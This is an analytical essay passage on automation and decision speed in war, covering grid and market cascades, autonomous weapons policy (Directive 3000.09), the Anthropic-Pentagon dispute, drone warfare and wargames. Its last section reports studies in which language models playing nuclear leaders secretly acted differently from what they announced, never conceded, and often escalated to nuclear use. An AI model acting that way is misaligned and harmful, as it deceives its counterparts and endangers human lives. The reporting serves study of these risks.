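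The investigators therefore recommended making reactors connect automatically and checking the settings at which power stations automatically disconnect. EPRI, an American research institute, put more weight on how the grid had been run, noting that operators had made more than a hundred manual switching actions that morning. Iberdrola and Endesa, two Spanish electricity companies that own power stations, paid for its review. Grid operators and regulators, including an expert from Spain's grid operator, made up the European panel. Each side had some reason to look harder at the other's equipment, but both agreed that manual switching was too slow.

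The cascade resembled the runaway exchange that scholars had feared in cyberspace, although there was no attack. Disconnecting was safe for each power station, but the combined effect was disastrous. People did not finish restoring Spain's transmission grid until about four the next morning.

### A pause built in on purpose

In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. Much of the selling was in E-Mini futures, contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. A fund manager's program sold about 35,000 of them in 13 minutes, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, a summary of the official report.

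At 2:45:28 p.m. New York time, the price fell 12.75 points in about half a second. Duffy (2010), testifying to the Senate for CME Group, which owns the exchange, said the drop triggered an automatic five-second pause in trading. Buyers came back and the price began to recover, even though the fund manager's program kept selling for another six minutes.

CME Group (2010) credited the pause with letting traders enter, change or cancel orders. The company was praising its own safeguard, but according to the official account, selling pressure did ease right after the pause. A single episode can't show whether prices would have recovered without it. The pause covered only the futures, and at about the same time a second shortage of buyers was developing in individual shares, some of which sold for a penny.

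Regulators therefore extended the idea to shares. From June 2010, trading in a large company's stock stopped for five minutes if its price moved 10% or more within five minutes, according to the *New Stock-by-Stock Circuit Breakers* bulletin. The rule could stop trading only after the price had moved that far. In May 2012 the SEC, the American market regulator, approved a replacement that blocks trades outside a band around the recent average price. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading stops for five minutes. The exchange can add another five minutes if buyers and sellers are still far apart on price, according to FINRA's *Guardrails for Market Volatility*.

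The trading pause is an institutional buffer, enforced by software, that postpones the harm so that people don't have to think faster. It works because every American market must observe it, so traders can't gain an advantage by trading elsewhere. A ship's captain has no similar buffer, because he can't stop an incoming missile for five minutes while he checks his radar.

### Where a machine has something safe to do

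Engineers can let a line relay disconnect a power line on its own because it has one narrow task, in a zone they have mapped, and they can check the recording of each operation for mistakes. Disconnecting is also a safe default, since a needless disconnection usually does little harm and is easy to undo, much like isolating an office laptop. A needless trading pause delays investors by a few minutes.

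Testing makes delegation safer only if somebody acts on the results. Exercises before 2003 had repeatedly shown that the coded query used to identify friendly aircraft was unreliable, and the Defense Science Board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Hawley reported that tests of later Patriot software still produced similar incidents, particularly when events didn't follow the script.

Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, suggested a way for people to take more responsibility for decisions at machine speed. Commanders would watch a fast weapon's choices in slowed-down simulations, then set out what it may do in an "advance control directive", modelled on the documents in which patients specify the treatment they would want if they could no longer choose. This would be a more deliberate form of pre-authorisation than switching a weapon to automatic. But a directive covers only the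 situations that somebody thought to simulate, and Patriot's makers and commanders missed some even though they had years to think about them.

Air defence often has no safe default. After a Patriot shot down an F-18 and killed its pilot, the Air Force barred Patriot crews from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to ask first, so Hawley considered Patriot out of the war from then on. By luck, no more missiles came, so the restriction did no harm.

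The Stark and Vincennes incidents roughly illustrate how hard it is to choose a rule for when to fire. Suppose that holding fire against a real attacker leads to 37 deaths, as on the Stark, and that firing at an innocent airliner kills 290 people. Firing then saves lives on average only if the chance that the aircraft is hostile is above 290 ÷ (290 + 37), or about 89%. If the only innocent aircraft it could be is a friendly jet with a crew of two, the threshold falls to 2 ÷ (2 + 37), or about 5%. An officer who doesn't know whether airliners are nearby can't tell which threshold to use, and neither can someone programming the weapon in advance.

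The same problem is far worse for a government that receives warning of a nuclear attack, because neither launching nor waiting is safe. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (*A Stable Nuclear Future?*, 2019) argued that the more countries feared losing their ability to retaliate, the more willing they would be to accept risky automation. They also warned that systems built on fixed rules often perform poorly in situations their designers didn't foresee. That is a concern here because no designer has seen a nuclear war between two nuclear-armed states.

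## What rules keep people in decisions about autonomous weapons

Pentagon Directive 3000.09 allows American crews to leave a Phalanx gun on automatic. Ashton Carter signed the directive in 2012 as deputy secretary of defense, and Kathleen Hicks, a later deputy secretary, reissued it in January 2023. It is an internal order, not a law, and it neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a human in the loop.

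### What the directive requires

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) defines a weapon system as autonomous if it can choose and attack targets by itself after somebody switches it on. A semi-autonomous weapon may track targets, suggest them and even time the shot, but a person has to choose the individual target or a "specific target group". A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as one, but a model of tank does not.

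| Type of weapon | What a person decides | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | Which target or specific group to attack | Not required |
| Autonomous, with an operator who can stop it | When to activate it and whether to intervene | Not required if it attacks only objects in order to defend bases, crewed vehicles and ships, or deployed drones; otherwise required |
| Autonomous, with nobody supervising | Whether, when and where to activate it | Required, except for non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, such as jamming |

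All these weapons must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), this means a person must assess the situation and decide to deploy the weapon, which may then operate on its own. Authorising the weapon's use in advance can therefore satisfy the rule.

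Nobody has officially defined "appropriate". According to Just Security's July 2026 analysis, *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, American diplomats described the phrase in 2016 as deliberately vague, because the right amount of judgment depends on where and how a weapon operates. That reason is sensible, since one rule has to cover both a gun that shoots at missiles over open sea and a drone that flies over a city. But the vagueness also makes it hard for an outsider to establish that anyone has broken the rule.

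A weapon must also finish its attack within the time and area that its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or get instructions from the operator. Its controls must show what it is doing and how to switch it off. Testers must try it in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts.

If the Army wanted a drone that searches a ten-kilometre square and attacks any artillery piece it finds, the drone would count as autonomous because its operator specifies only a type of target. It would need senior review because it isn't defending anything. The undersecretary for policy, the undersecretary for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs would have to approve it before formal development. Before the Army fielded it, the undersecretary for acquisition would replace the undersecretary for research, and the three officials would check the test results, the training and the legal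 review. A substantial change to the drone's algorithms or targets would require a new review. The drone would not need senior review if it could attack only guns that an operator had selected.

The deputy secretary can also waive the review in cases of "urgent military need." Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office in charge of the 2023 revision, told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system," according to Breaking Defense.

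Outsiders can't tell how strict the reviewers are. DefenseScoop (2023) reported that Pentagon officials had repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had gone through the process. Just Security infers from the directive that the United States doesn't currently authorise fully autonomous offensive weapons, but adds that the Pentagon has never said so directly. Outsiders can't confirm this from the directive alone, because the reviewers have the power to approve such a weapon.

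The directive also excludes "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities", so a program like MonsterMind, which would reportedly have counterattacked automatically, would not need this review. The separate rules for approving cyber operations would still apply to its use, but the government has kept the main one secret.

### What the January memorandum changed

On 9 January 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the Pentagon, now also called the Department of War, to become an "AI-first" force. In his strategy memorandum (Department of War, 2026), he called military AI a race in which "speed wins" and wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He wanted the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their release, and told officials to write "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services within 180 days. He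 also created a board that can waive any requirement not set by statute.

Accounts differ on how the memorandum affected Directive 3000.09. Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* claims that it "apparently removed" the requirement for human judgment. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) notes that Hegseth left out any mention of ethical AI but did not explicitly rescind the policy on human control.

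Defense One's reading fits the text better. Hegseth mentioned neither the directive nor human judgment, and in June a Pentagon official still cited the directive as current policy. But Human Rights Watch had reason for concern. The directive isn't a statute, so the new board might be able to waive parts of it. The deputy secretary could already skip the review to meet an urgent need. The board could perhaps skip it just because it was slow, although there is no public sign that it has.

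### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The Pentagon's demand for "any lawful use" led to a public dispute with Anthropic. The military already used Anthropic's AI model, Claude, for intelligence analysis, planning and cyber operations. According to the Congressional Research Service, American forces reportedly used Claude in the January 2026 operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic reportedly asked how the Pentagon was using its model, and officials began to worry that the company might try to restrict them. The Pentagon asked AI companies to allow all lawful purposes. Anthropic agreed to adapt its policies but insisted on exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

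In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive wrote that autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but that today's leading AI systems were "simply not reliable enough" to run them (Amodei, 2026). He said that using these systems anyway would endanger American troops and civilians, and that he had offered to work with the Pentagon on making them more reliable. As far as Anthropic knew, he wrote, the two exceptions had not hindered the military. He accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

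On 26 February, before Amodei's statement that day, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell wrote that the department had no interest in mass domestic surveillance or in deploying autonomous weapons, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. But he wanted access for "all lawful purposes" and argued that Anthropic's restrictions could jeopardise military operations.

Supporters of the government based their case on democratic control, because voters can remove a president who makes bad decisions about war but not the head of a software company. In the America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Joel Thayer, a lawyer at the institute, accepted that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but thought it could not embed itself in military systems and still keep "a private veto over lawful operations".

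On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth had the company designated a supply-chain risk, and the Pentagon quickly signed a deal with Anthropic's competitor OpenAI. Anthropic sued in two courts and got different results. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) describes both rulings. In August a federal judge, Rita Lin, found that the government had wanted to make an example of Anthropic for criticising it and that it had no reason to believe the company would sabotage its model. Her ruling is still in effect.

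In September an appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one. The majority thought Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" is not the kind of risk the law covers. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). The court had still not decided whether to rehear it on 20 November, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought it probably would.

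Neither Anthropic nor the Pentagon proposed to let Claude choose targets by itself in 2026. They disagreed about who should set the limit. Directive 3000.09 allows autonomous weapons that pass review, so "all lawful purposes" includes them. Parnell's assurance that the Pentagon did not want such weapons was a weak safeguard, because the Pentagon could change its mind. A company's refusal is also a weak safeguard, because the military can buy from a competitor.

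Google may have found a compromise. According to press reports summarised by Fudan University in China, Google's contract permits any lawful government purpose and includes wording against autonomous weapons without appropriate human supervision, but does not let Google veto an operation. Such wording states the company's preference but leaves the decision to the government.

### The order to rewrite the directive

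On 5 June Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It requires agencies to prevent companies from disabling or materially altering AI systems that troops depend on, and to end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the new policy. It also requires Hegseth to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year. The update must ensure that AI systems "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". NSPM-11 does not specify whether to keep, strengthen or drop the directive's wording on human judgment.

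Observers therefore had to guess what the update would change. In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, a joint assessment with Nguyen, Horowitz saw more continuity than change in the memorandum and thought an update to the directive made sense because the technology was moving so fast. Small Wars Journal suggested that the Pentagon might relax its thresholds for non-lethal or lower-risk systems.

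Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona worried about the deadline and asked Hegseth in a letter how the Pentagon would prevent friendly fire if it shortened testing (Gallego 2026). He also warned that an enemy could trick a poorly tested weapon into killing civilians in an allied country so that the ally would close its bases to American forces.

The 90 days ended on 3 September 2026. As of early December, there was no public text of a revised directive and no public report that Hegseth had signed one. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a revision exists, and the 2023 text is the latest they can read. Congress may know more, because a 2023 law requires the secretary to notify the defence committees of any change within 30 days and explain it.

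Congress is also considering rules. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes the draft defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June. The bill would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" and the existing review process into law. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon and stop it, and the weapon would have to record how it selected targets. The Pentagon would have to track failures and near misses. The bill would also forbid using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but not for nuclear targeting.

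The senators' bill would still allow autonomous weapons, and it urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* points out that the text doesn't detail what human judgment, the bill's central phrase, would look like when planners use AI to prepare an attack. The bill would mainly make the safeguards harder to remove, because Hegseth's board can't waive a statute. But the Pentagon office that would judge the tests faced a proposed budget cut of two-thirds. The House committee's version was shorter and left more to the Pentagon. Neither version had become law by July.

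On 30 September, Hegseth announced Autonomous Warfare Command, a new headquarters for robotic weapons. It was meant to fix a purchasing system that can't keep up with technology (Oliverio, 2026, *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*). A memorandum of 30 November sets a target of 1 October 2027 for the command's first operations (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Creating the command in full requires legislation, but its planners wrote that Hegseth could delegate existing powers if Congress didn't act. Its published mission is to build and sustain large numbers of cheap unmanned systems. The mission doesn't cover who approves their targets, but the command will probably send many more weapons to the directive's reviewers.

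### Which decisions people made in Ukraine and Iran

Most drone strikes in Ukraine still involve several people. *Defining Autonomy*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a typical strike by either side as needing three to six people for each small attack drone. They include a pilot, someone who watches the sensors, an engineer who prepares the explosive and a commander who decides whether to attack. CSIS doesn't report how long the commander has to decide.

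Some drones can finish an attack without their pilot, because radio jamming can cut the connection before they arrive. In June 2025, Ukraine used small drones to attack airfields deep inside Russia in Operation Spiderweb. Just Security reports that human operators selected the final targets on their screens, and that the drones could adjust their course and continue if they lost the signal. No public account gives how long the operators had to choose.

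After the signal is lost, nobody can change that choice. If a drone flying at 20 metres per second loses contact 400 metres from a truck, the pilot can't call it off during the last 20 seconds, even if an ambulance pulls up beside the truck. Attacking a parked bomber this way is much less risky, because little is likely to change around it in 20 seconds.

According to Ukrainian intelligence, Russia deployed an autonomous drone, the V2U, in February 2025. It can reportedly find, select and attack a target without contact with an operator. If so, Russian crews decided only whether to launch it and where to send it. They could take as long as they liked over those decisions but had no chance to judge the target the drone found.

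These reports come from Ukraine, which is at war with Russia, and even analysts sympathetic to Ukraine are unsure how to classify the drone. CSIS writes in one passage that nobody has yet fielded a drone with true end-to-end autonomy, though Russia is the closest, and in another that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. The V2U is good evidence that Russia wants a drone that jamming can't stop, but it is weaker evidence of how well the drone can distinguish targets, such as a tank from a bus.

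In the 2026 war with Iran, AI helped earlier, when planners were deciding what to strike. NOTUS reported that Claude had helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the American campaign. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reported that the military said humans made the final decisions, but the military has not published how long those decisions took.

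A thousand attacks in a day is one every 86 seconds. If ten officers had worked around the clock, each reviewing different targets, they could have spent about 14 minutes on each one. Reviewers may well have had longer, because planners usually draw up lists of fixed targets long before a war.

Early in the war, American forces mistakenly struck a girls' school that their records listed as a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data. It isn't publicly known whether AI proposed that target.

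Directive 3000.09 would not have required senior review for software of this kind, because a program that recommends targets to a person is at most part of a semi-autonomous weapon. CSIS argues that the definition should cover targeting software that can select targets and direct weapons by itself, even if the munition is simple. This would close a gap, since the software may make the most important choice long before anyone fires.

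The directive doesn't require a human operator to always be in the loop. In June a Pentagon official told NOTUS that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities", which may describe what American forces do in practice.

### When approval becomes a formality

Approval is nominal when an officer has the authority to refuse a target but not enough time or information to find a reason to reject it. This can happen without any change in the rules if software proposes targets faster than people can check them.

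Suppose software proposes 100 targets a day and five of them are wrong. Officers with enough time catch nine out of ten mistakes, so one wrongful strike gets through every two days. The software then improves and proposes 1,000 targets a day with the same error rate and the same number of officers. If the hurried officers catch only three in ten of the 50 wrong targets, 35 wrongful strikes get through each day. The military attacks about ten times as many targets but makes 70 times as many mistakes. To return to one mistake every two days without more officers, the software would have to be wrong only about once in 1,400 proposals.

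Habit also weakens human review. An officer who has approved 95 good proposals in a row will find it hard to look closely at the next one, as Hawley found with Patriot crews. Extra time doesn't always help. An officer who checks a proposed target against the same outdated record that the software used will probably approve it whether the check takes a minute or an hour. A useful review needs a second source, such as a recent photograph.

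The law may still treat the officer as the person who decided. Invezz's *Anthropic-Pentagon clash raises key question* (2026) called such an officer a "legal shock absorber", who takes the blame for a decision that others effectively made. Researchers at the Pentagon's Institute for National Strategic Studies suggest spreading human influence over the whole process instead of concentrating it at a single point. People could set the rules for the software, decide which data it may use and limit how many targets it may propose.

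Nobody outside the military can tell whether officers' approval of attacks in Iran was nominal. The number of attacks alone can't establish it, and a low rejection rate could mean either that the software was good or that the officers weren't really checking. Commanders could find out by planting wrong targets in an exercise and counting how many the officers catch.

### The case for speed

A weapon that needs a person's permission for each shot stops working when the enemy jams its radio. CSIS calls this radio link a tether and considers it the main weakness of today's drones. Each drone also needs a crew of several people, which limits how many drones an army can use. Drones now carry out roughly 80% of strike missions on both sides in Ukraine.

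Autonomy can also save soldiers' lives. After Iran shot down an American F-15E in April 2026, the United States used 155 aircraft and hundreds of people to rescue its crew of two, which would not have been necessary if the aircraft had been unmanned.

Defenders have an even stronger reason to automate, since a small drone may be only seconds away when they see it. On 2 October, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) quoted a spokesperson for the Pentagon's counter-drone task force who would not accept "a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat". CSIS argues that the United States will fall behind if it only deliberates, because Russia learns from every battle. It wants American forces to begin in their own exercises, with careful evaluation, before a war forces them to improvise.

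Some of this language mixes two kinds of speed, much as officials did in 2012. Hegseth's "speed wins" mostly concerns how fast the Pentagon buys and updates software. An army can replace its targeting software every month and still give an officer an hour to approve each strike. The argument from jamming is sounder, because an operator can't be consulted when the link to the drone is jammed. That justifies letting a drone finish an attack that a person has chosen, but letting the drone choose the attack needs further justification.

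A bombing campaign also leaves more time for decisions than an incoming missile does. A command bunker will usually still be there tomorrow, so a commander who is short of people to review targets can often strike fewer of them today. The delay may let the enemy move missile launchers or recover from the first strikes, which can lead to more deaths, but commanders have time to weigh that risk.

### The case for limits and the talks at the United Nations

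Human Rights Watch argues that autonomous weapons would struggle to tell civilians from combatants because machines can't interpret subtle signs of people's intentions. A man walking towards a checkpoint with something in his hands may be surrendering, attacking or carrying bread. Biases in the software could also put some groups at greater risk. And because the systems are opaque and unpredictable, holding an operator or developer responsible for an unlawful killing would be difficult. Human Rights Watch (2023) therefore considered Directive 3000.09 an inadequate response, even though the revision showed the Pentagon took the subject seriously.

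Gallego told NOTUS that taking people out of the decision makes it easier to kill, and so easier to go to war.

The argument about telling people apart is strongest in towns and weakest at sea or against military radars. Israel's Harpy drone has been able to find and destroy radars by itself since the early 1990s, and civilians rarely carry anything that resembles one. The argument may also weaken as AI improves, and humans make terrible mistakes too, as the crew of the Vincennes did. The objection about responsibility would hold even if a machine made fewer mistakes than a soldier, because somebody would still have to answer for the ones it made. NSPM-11 makes commanders accountable, but this will mean little if they couldn't have foreseen what the weapon would do.

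Human Rights Watch wants a treaty that bans some autonomous weapons and regulates the rest. Governments have discussed such weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN agreement on arms that cause excessive or indiscriminate harm. They set up a group of experts in 2016, and in 2023 the UN called for a binding treaty by 2026. Governments met in Geneva in March 2026 to work on a draft text. According to a July assessment in Just Security, the talks had made only modest progress, partly because governments still disagreed about what counts as an autonomous weapon. The convention's members decide by consensus, so a single government can block a treaty.

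## Which sources of delay would survive in the physical world

Rules like Directive 3000.09 slow decisions only as long as governments keep them. In cyber conflict, circumstances also gave leaders time, because serious attacks took months to prepare, did limited damage and left the victim able to respond later. Some of those conditions came from the nature of computer networks, so they may not hold when software controls a missile or a crane.

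| Buffer | Why cyber conflict has it | In the physical case | What could replace it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Attackers need secret access to a system somebody else designed | Mostly gone once armed machines are within range | Distance between the two sides' forces |
| Approval | Governments require it and can usually afford the delay | Survives for planned attacks, but is too slow for much close defence | Limits set in advance |
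| Freedom to wait | The victim's armed forces survive a cyber attack | Survives only if enough forces would outlast a first strike | Hidden, dispersed or spare forces |
| Doubt about the attacker | Intruders can hide where they are and whom they work for | Weaker, since radar often shows where a weapon came from | Direct contact with the other side before retaliating |
| Reversible effects | Victims can often restore data and power | Gone when people die, but partly there when only machines are lost | Jamming or disabling machines instead of hitting crews |
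| Firebreak | People treat hacking as different from armed force | Gone, because a physical attack is already armed force | Perhaps a new line at the first human death |

Sandworm spent 19 months on its first blackout because it had to learn one particular system from the inside. An attacker can hit a power station with a missile without learning how the station works. Missiles also take years to develop, but their makers finish before the crisis begins, and their owners can aim them at a different target the next day. The remaining delay is the time needed to move machines into position, which can take days. Much of this movement is visible to satellites, so the other side gets a warning that a hidden intrusion would not give.

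That delay ends when the machines arrive, and uncrewed machines can stay longer than crewed ones. Horowitz and colleagues noted that B-2 bomber pilots had flown for at most 40 hours at a time, while uncrewed aircraft had already flown for 80.

A slow weapon doesn't always give people time they can use. Russia has been developing a nuclear-armed torpedo, Status-6, which at its reported top speed would need about 41 hours to reach New York from the strait between Greenland and Iceland. Russia and the United States could agree to a ceasefire in that time, but the torpedo would still arrive if nobody could recall it.

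Doubt about who was attacking slowed retaliation in cyberspace, sometimes by months. In the physical world, a radar track shows within seconds who owns an incoming weapon, which removes one reason to wait. Leaders may still not know who ordered the attack, and this doubt is more dangerous because they may not notice it. Horowitz and colleagues describe "catalytic" escalation, in which a third country hacks one side's autonomous weapon and uses it to attack the other. The victim would correctly identify the weapon's owner but wrongly conclude that the owner had ordered the attack.

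### An intrusion and a swarm

Suppose an analyst at a power company notices an unfamiliar login on the office network, and the intruder, who has much better tools than Sandworm had, could cause a blackout in 30 days. If the company needs 3 days to confirm the intrusion and 2 to remove the intruder, its managers have 30 − 3 − 2 = 25 days to decide. Using all 25 would be foolish, since the intruder may have arrived weeks before anyone noticed, but they can wait until the next day to decide. If they disconnect the office network and turn out to be wrong, they can reconnect it, and the bills go out a day late.

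Suppose the radar at a border post picks up 40 drones 12 kilometres away, flying towards the post at 40 metres per second over land that both countries claim. They will arrive in 300 seconds. The crew needs 60 seconds to identify them and 90 to shoot them down, which leaves the commander 150 seconds to decide whether to fire.

The decision is harder because the commander does not know whether the drones carry explosives or only cameras. His government says the border runs 4 kilometres in front of the post, and the drones will reach it after 200 seconds. To stop them, he must start firing by the 210th second. If his orders are to hold fire until they cross, he has 10 seconds to start firing.

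If the commander of a post waits too long to fire, he could lose the post and everyone in it. If he fires by mistake, the harm depends on what he shoots at. If he destroys 40 camera drones, the other country loses some equipment and has a grievance. If he also fires on the trucks that launched them, he kills their crews, which no apology or payment can undo.

The distinction between blocking and retaliating therefore still helps. The commander has to stop the drones now, but his government could decide next week whether to hit the trucks. The distinction is less useful if the trucks are about to launch a second swarm, because hitting them is then part of defending the post. It is also less useful if the drones are heading for an airfield full of bombers, as Ukraine's were in Operation Spiderweb, because a government that waits may lose some of the forces it would have used later.

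### Whether competition forces delegation

Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green argue that the pressure for speed can build up from small advantages. A machine that reacts sooner wins more individual engagements, and a force with many such machines can run a whole campaign faster. An opponent that still consults people may lose before it realizes it is losing. Some Chinese scholars call the point at which combat becomes too fast for human decisions a "battlefield singularity". Fear of reaching it could lead a nuclear-armed state to automate its launch procedures, let field commanders launch, or plan to strike first.

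The decision window shows why neither side would want to stay slow. In a hypothetical case, two neighbours each fear that the other will destroy their missiles on the ground. Each can see the other preparing a strike, which takes 30 minutes, and the missiles take another 15 to arrive, so 45 minutes pass between the first sign and the impact. The victim needs 5 minutes to notice the preparations and 30 to launch its own missiles. That leaves its leaders 45 − 5 − 30 = 10 minutes to decide.

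If one country automates its preparations and cuts them from 30 minutes to 5, its own leaders have 45 − 5 − 5 = 35 minutes to decide. Its neighbour's leaders have 20 − 5 − 30 = −15 minutes, so they have no time to decide. If the neighbour then automates too, the leaders of both countries are back to 20 − 5 − 5 = 10 minutes.

Each side has spent a great deal of money to end up with the window it started with, and neither can safely go back alone. Both are also worse off than before, because a phone call between the capitals takes as long as it always did but now has to fit into the 20 minutes between first sign and impact instead of 45. Horowitz and colleagues make a similar point in a footnote, warning that automation may help when one side has it and do harm when both do.

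In the example, the pressure to delegate comes from the fear of losing the missiles. If enough of them would survive a strike, their owner could check what had happened and reply the next day, however quickly the neighbour could launch. So Horowitz and colleagues' warning about insecure nuclear powers doesn't imply that every state will delegate. Lohn's point about cyber conflict also applies here, since fear that a rival will delegate could matter more than the quality of the machines.

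A contributor to Japan's Sasakawa Peace Foundation considers it inevitable that "thinking machines" will come to the battlefield, and thinks they may increase the risk of unintended escalation. Such machines have largely arrived, but it doesn't follow that they will also decide when to start shooting or whom to punish. A country can need automatic guns to defend its airfields without having a military reason to automate the decision to bomb another country's airfields.

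### Flash wars

A "flash war" would be a military version of the 2010 flash crash. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* lists it among the risks that analysts commonly expect from military AI. Suppose one country's patrol drone malfunctions and fires. The other country's drones shoot back, as programmed. The first country's drones register an attack and call in more drones. After the malfunction, each program follows sensible instructions, as the trading programs and the Spanish power stations did, but nobody planned how the programs would interact.

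The military case is worse than the financial one because no one has authority over both armies, whereas a futures exchange could pause trading for everybody. Exchanges also cancelled the most extreme trades after the crash, but deaths in war can't be reversed.

A runaway exchange would also be harder to sustain in the physical world. A trading program can place thousands of orders a second at almost no cost, but drones have to fly to their targets, and most attack drones work only once. If each side has 200 ready within range and sends 50 in each five-minute round, the drones are gone in 20 minutes, and bringing up more takes hours. A fully automatic exchange would therefore probably end in an unplanned pause. Leaders could use it, but by then 400 drones would have done their damage and both publics might be demanding more attacks.

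The analogy with trading is good evidence that interacting programs can surprise their owners. It is little help in estimating how likely a flash war is, because trading firms run such programs against each other every day and armies have rarely done so.

### RAND's war game

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Wong and colleagues at RAND, describes a wargame set in a future where China is the dominant power in its region and the United States, Japan and South Korea are trying to balance against it. All sides had AI and autonomous weapons, and players could change how much autonomy their forces had.

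The speed of the autonomous systems did lead to unintended escalation. Wong said in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that the machines escalated in ways people "didn't expect and couldn't manage". The fighting went on to kill people, and the first deaths "really raised the temperature". Her team had wondered whether robots might destroy each other without anyone caring.

This suggests that the distinction between losing a machine and losing a life could become a new firebreak. President Trump's decision in 2019 to call off air strikes after Iran shot down an uncrewed drone fits that idea. CNA's *Impact of Unmanned Systems to Escalation Dynamics*, a study of naval competition by an American research organisation, also concluded that uncrewed systems aren't equivalent to crewed ones. But if leaders think that shooting at drones is safe, they will probably do it more often, and eventually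 falling wreckage will hit someone.

Players also used the autonomy settings to signal resolve, which complicates the argument about competition. They handed control to machines partly to look determined, whether or not they needed the speed. A government that says its weapons will fire automatically tells its opponent that it can no longer back down. The threat may work, but the government gives up the chance to reconsider if the alarm is false.

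The game is useful evidence that experienced people can lose track of machines they have deployed, but it is a weak forecast. The researchers called their work exploratory, and since no such forces existed, someone had to imagine how the machines would behave. According to War on the Rocks, games also give players "a strong bias toward action that runs contrary to reality", and players' backgrounds influence the results in ways that are hard to measure. But the Naval War College players who declined to answer devastating cyber attacks were subject to the same bias, so it can't fully explain what happened in RAND's game.

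### Language models as crisis leaders

In newer simulations, AI models play the leaders. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games, with 329 turns in total. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from what it had announced. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and both sides moved at the same time.

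Twelve of Payne's games had a deadline, and GPT-5.2 escalated much further in those. Payne scored actions on a scale where 450 meant using tactical nuclear weapons and 1,000 meant all-out nuclear war. The median of GPT-5.2's highest score in each game was 175 without a deadline and 900 with one. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a deadline. Against the other two models, it lost all four open-ended games and won six of the eight with deadlines.

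No model chose any of the eight concessions available. Threats worked badly, since the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time after a nuclear-level action.

*King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (King's College London, 2026) gave the study its most widely repeated number. Signalling includes alerts and posturing, so the 95% figure does not measure how often models used nuclear weapons. Tactical nuclear use was still common, occurring in 64% to 86% of games depending on the model.

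The short deadlines that seem dangerous in these results were set in turns, so a model had as long to think on the last turn as on the first. The games therefore tested how models behave when they know they are about to lose for good, rather than when they have too little time to think. Payne also acknowledges that the effects of the deadlines are hard to separate from those of the stories that came with them. Every game also ended with a winner, so a losing model had little reason to settle for a modest defeat.

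The accidents in Payne's games bear more directly on machine speed. On any move there was a small chance that the simulation would replace a model's choice with a more aggressive one, and the opponent couldn't tell that this had happened. At least one accident happened in 86% of the games. A chance of only 6% per move would produce roughly that result in a game of average length, about 31 moves, because 1 − 0.94³¹ is about 85%. Both times that GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war, an accident had escalated its choice, which was a final nuclear warning in one game and a wider but still limited nuclear campaign in the other. People who make 31 moves over a month have time to explain an accident, but they would lose that time if machines made the moves in a minute.

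A much larger test produced less aggressive responses. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used 151 scenarios, varying the country and the wording to make 9,514 prompts. Eight models answered each prompt five times, for 380,560 responses. In the half of the scenarios that concerned escalation, the models could choose not to escalate, or to threaten or use conventional or nuclear force. They threatened or used nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of responses, depending on the model. Nuclear use was rare. Gemini chose it most often, at 1.9%, and was also the most likely to choose no escalation.

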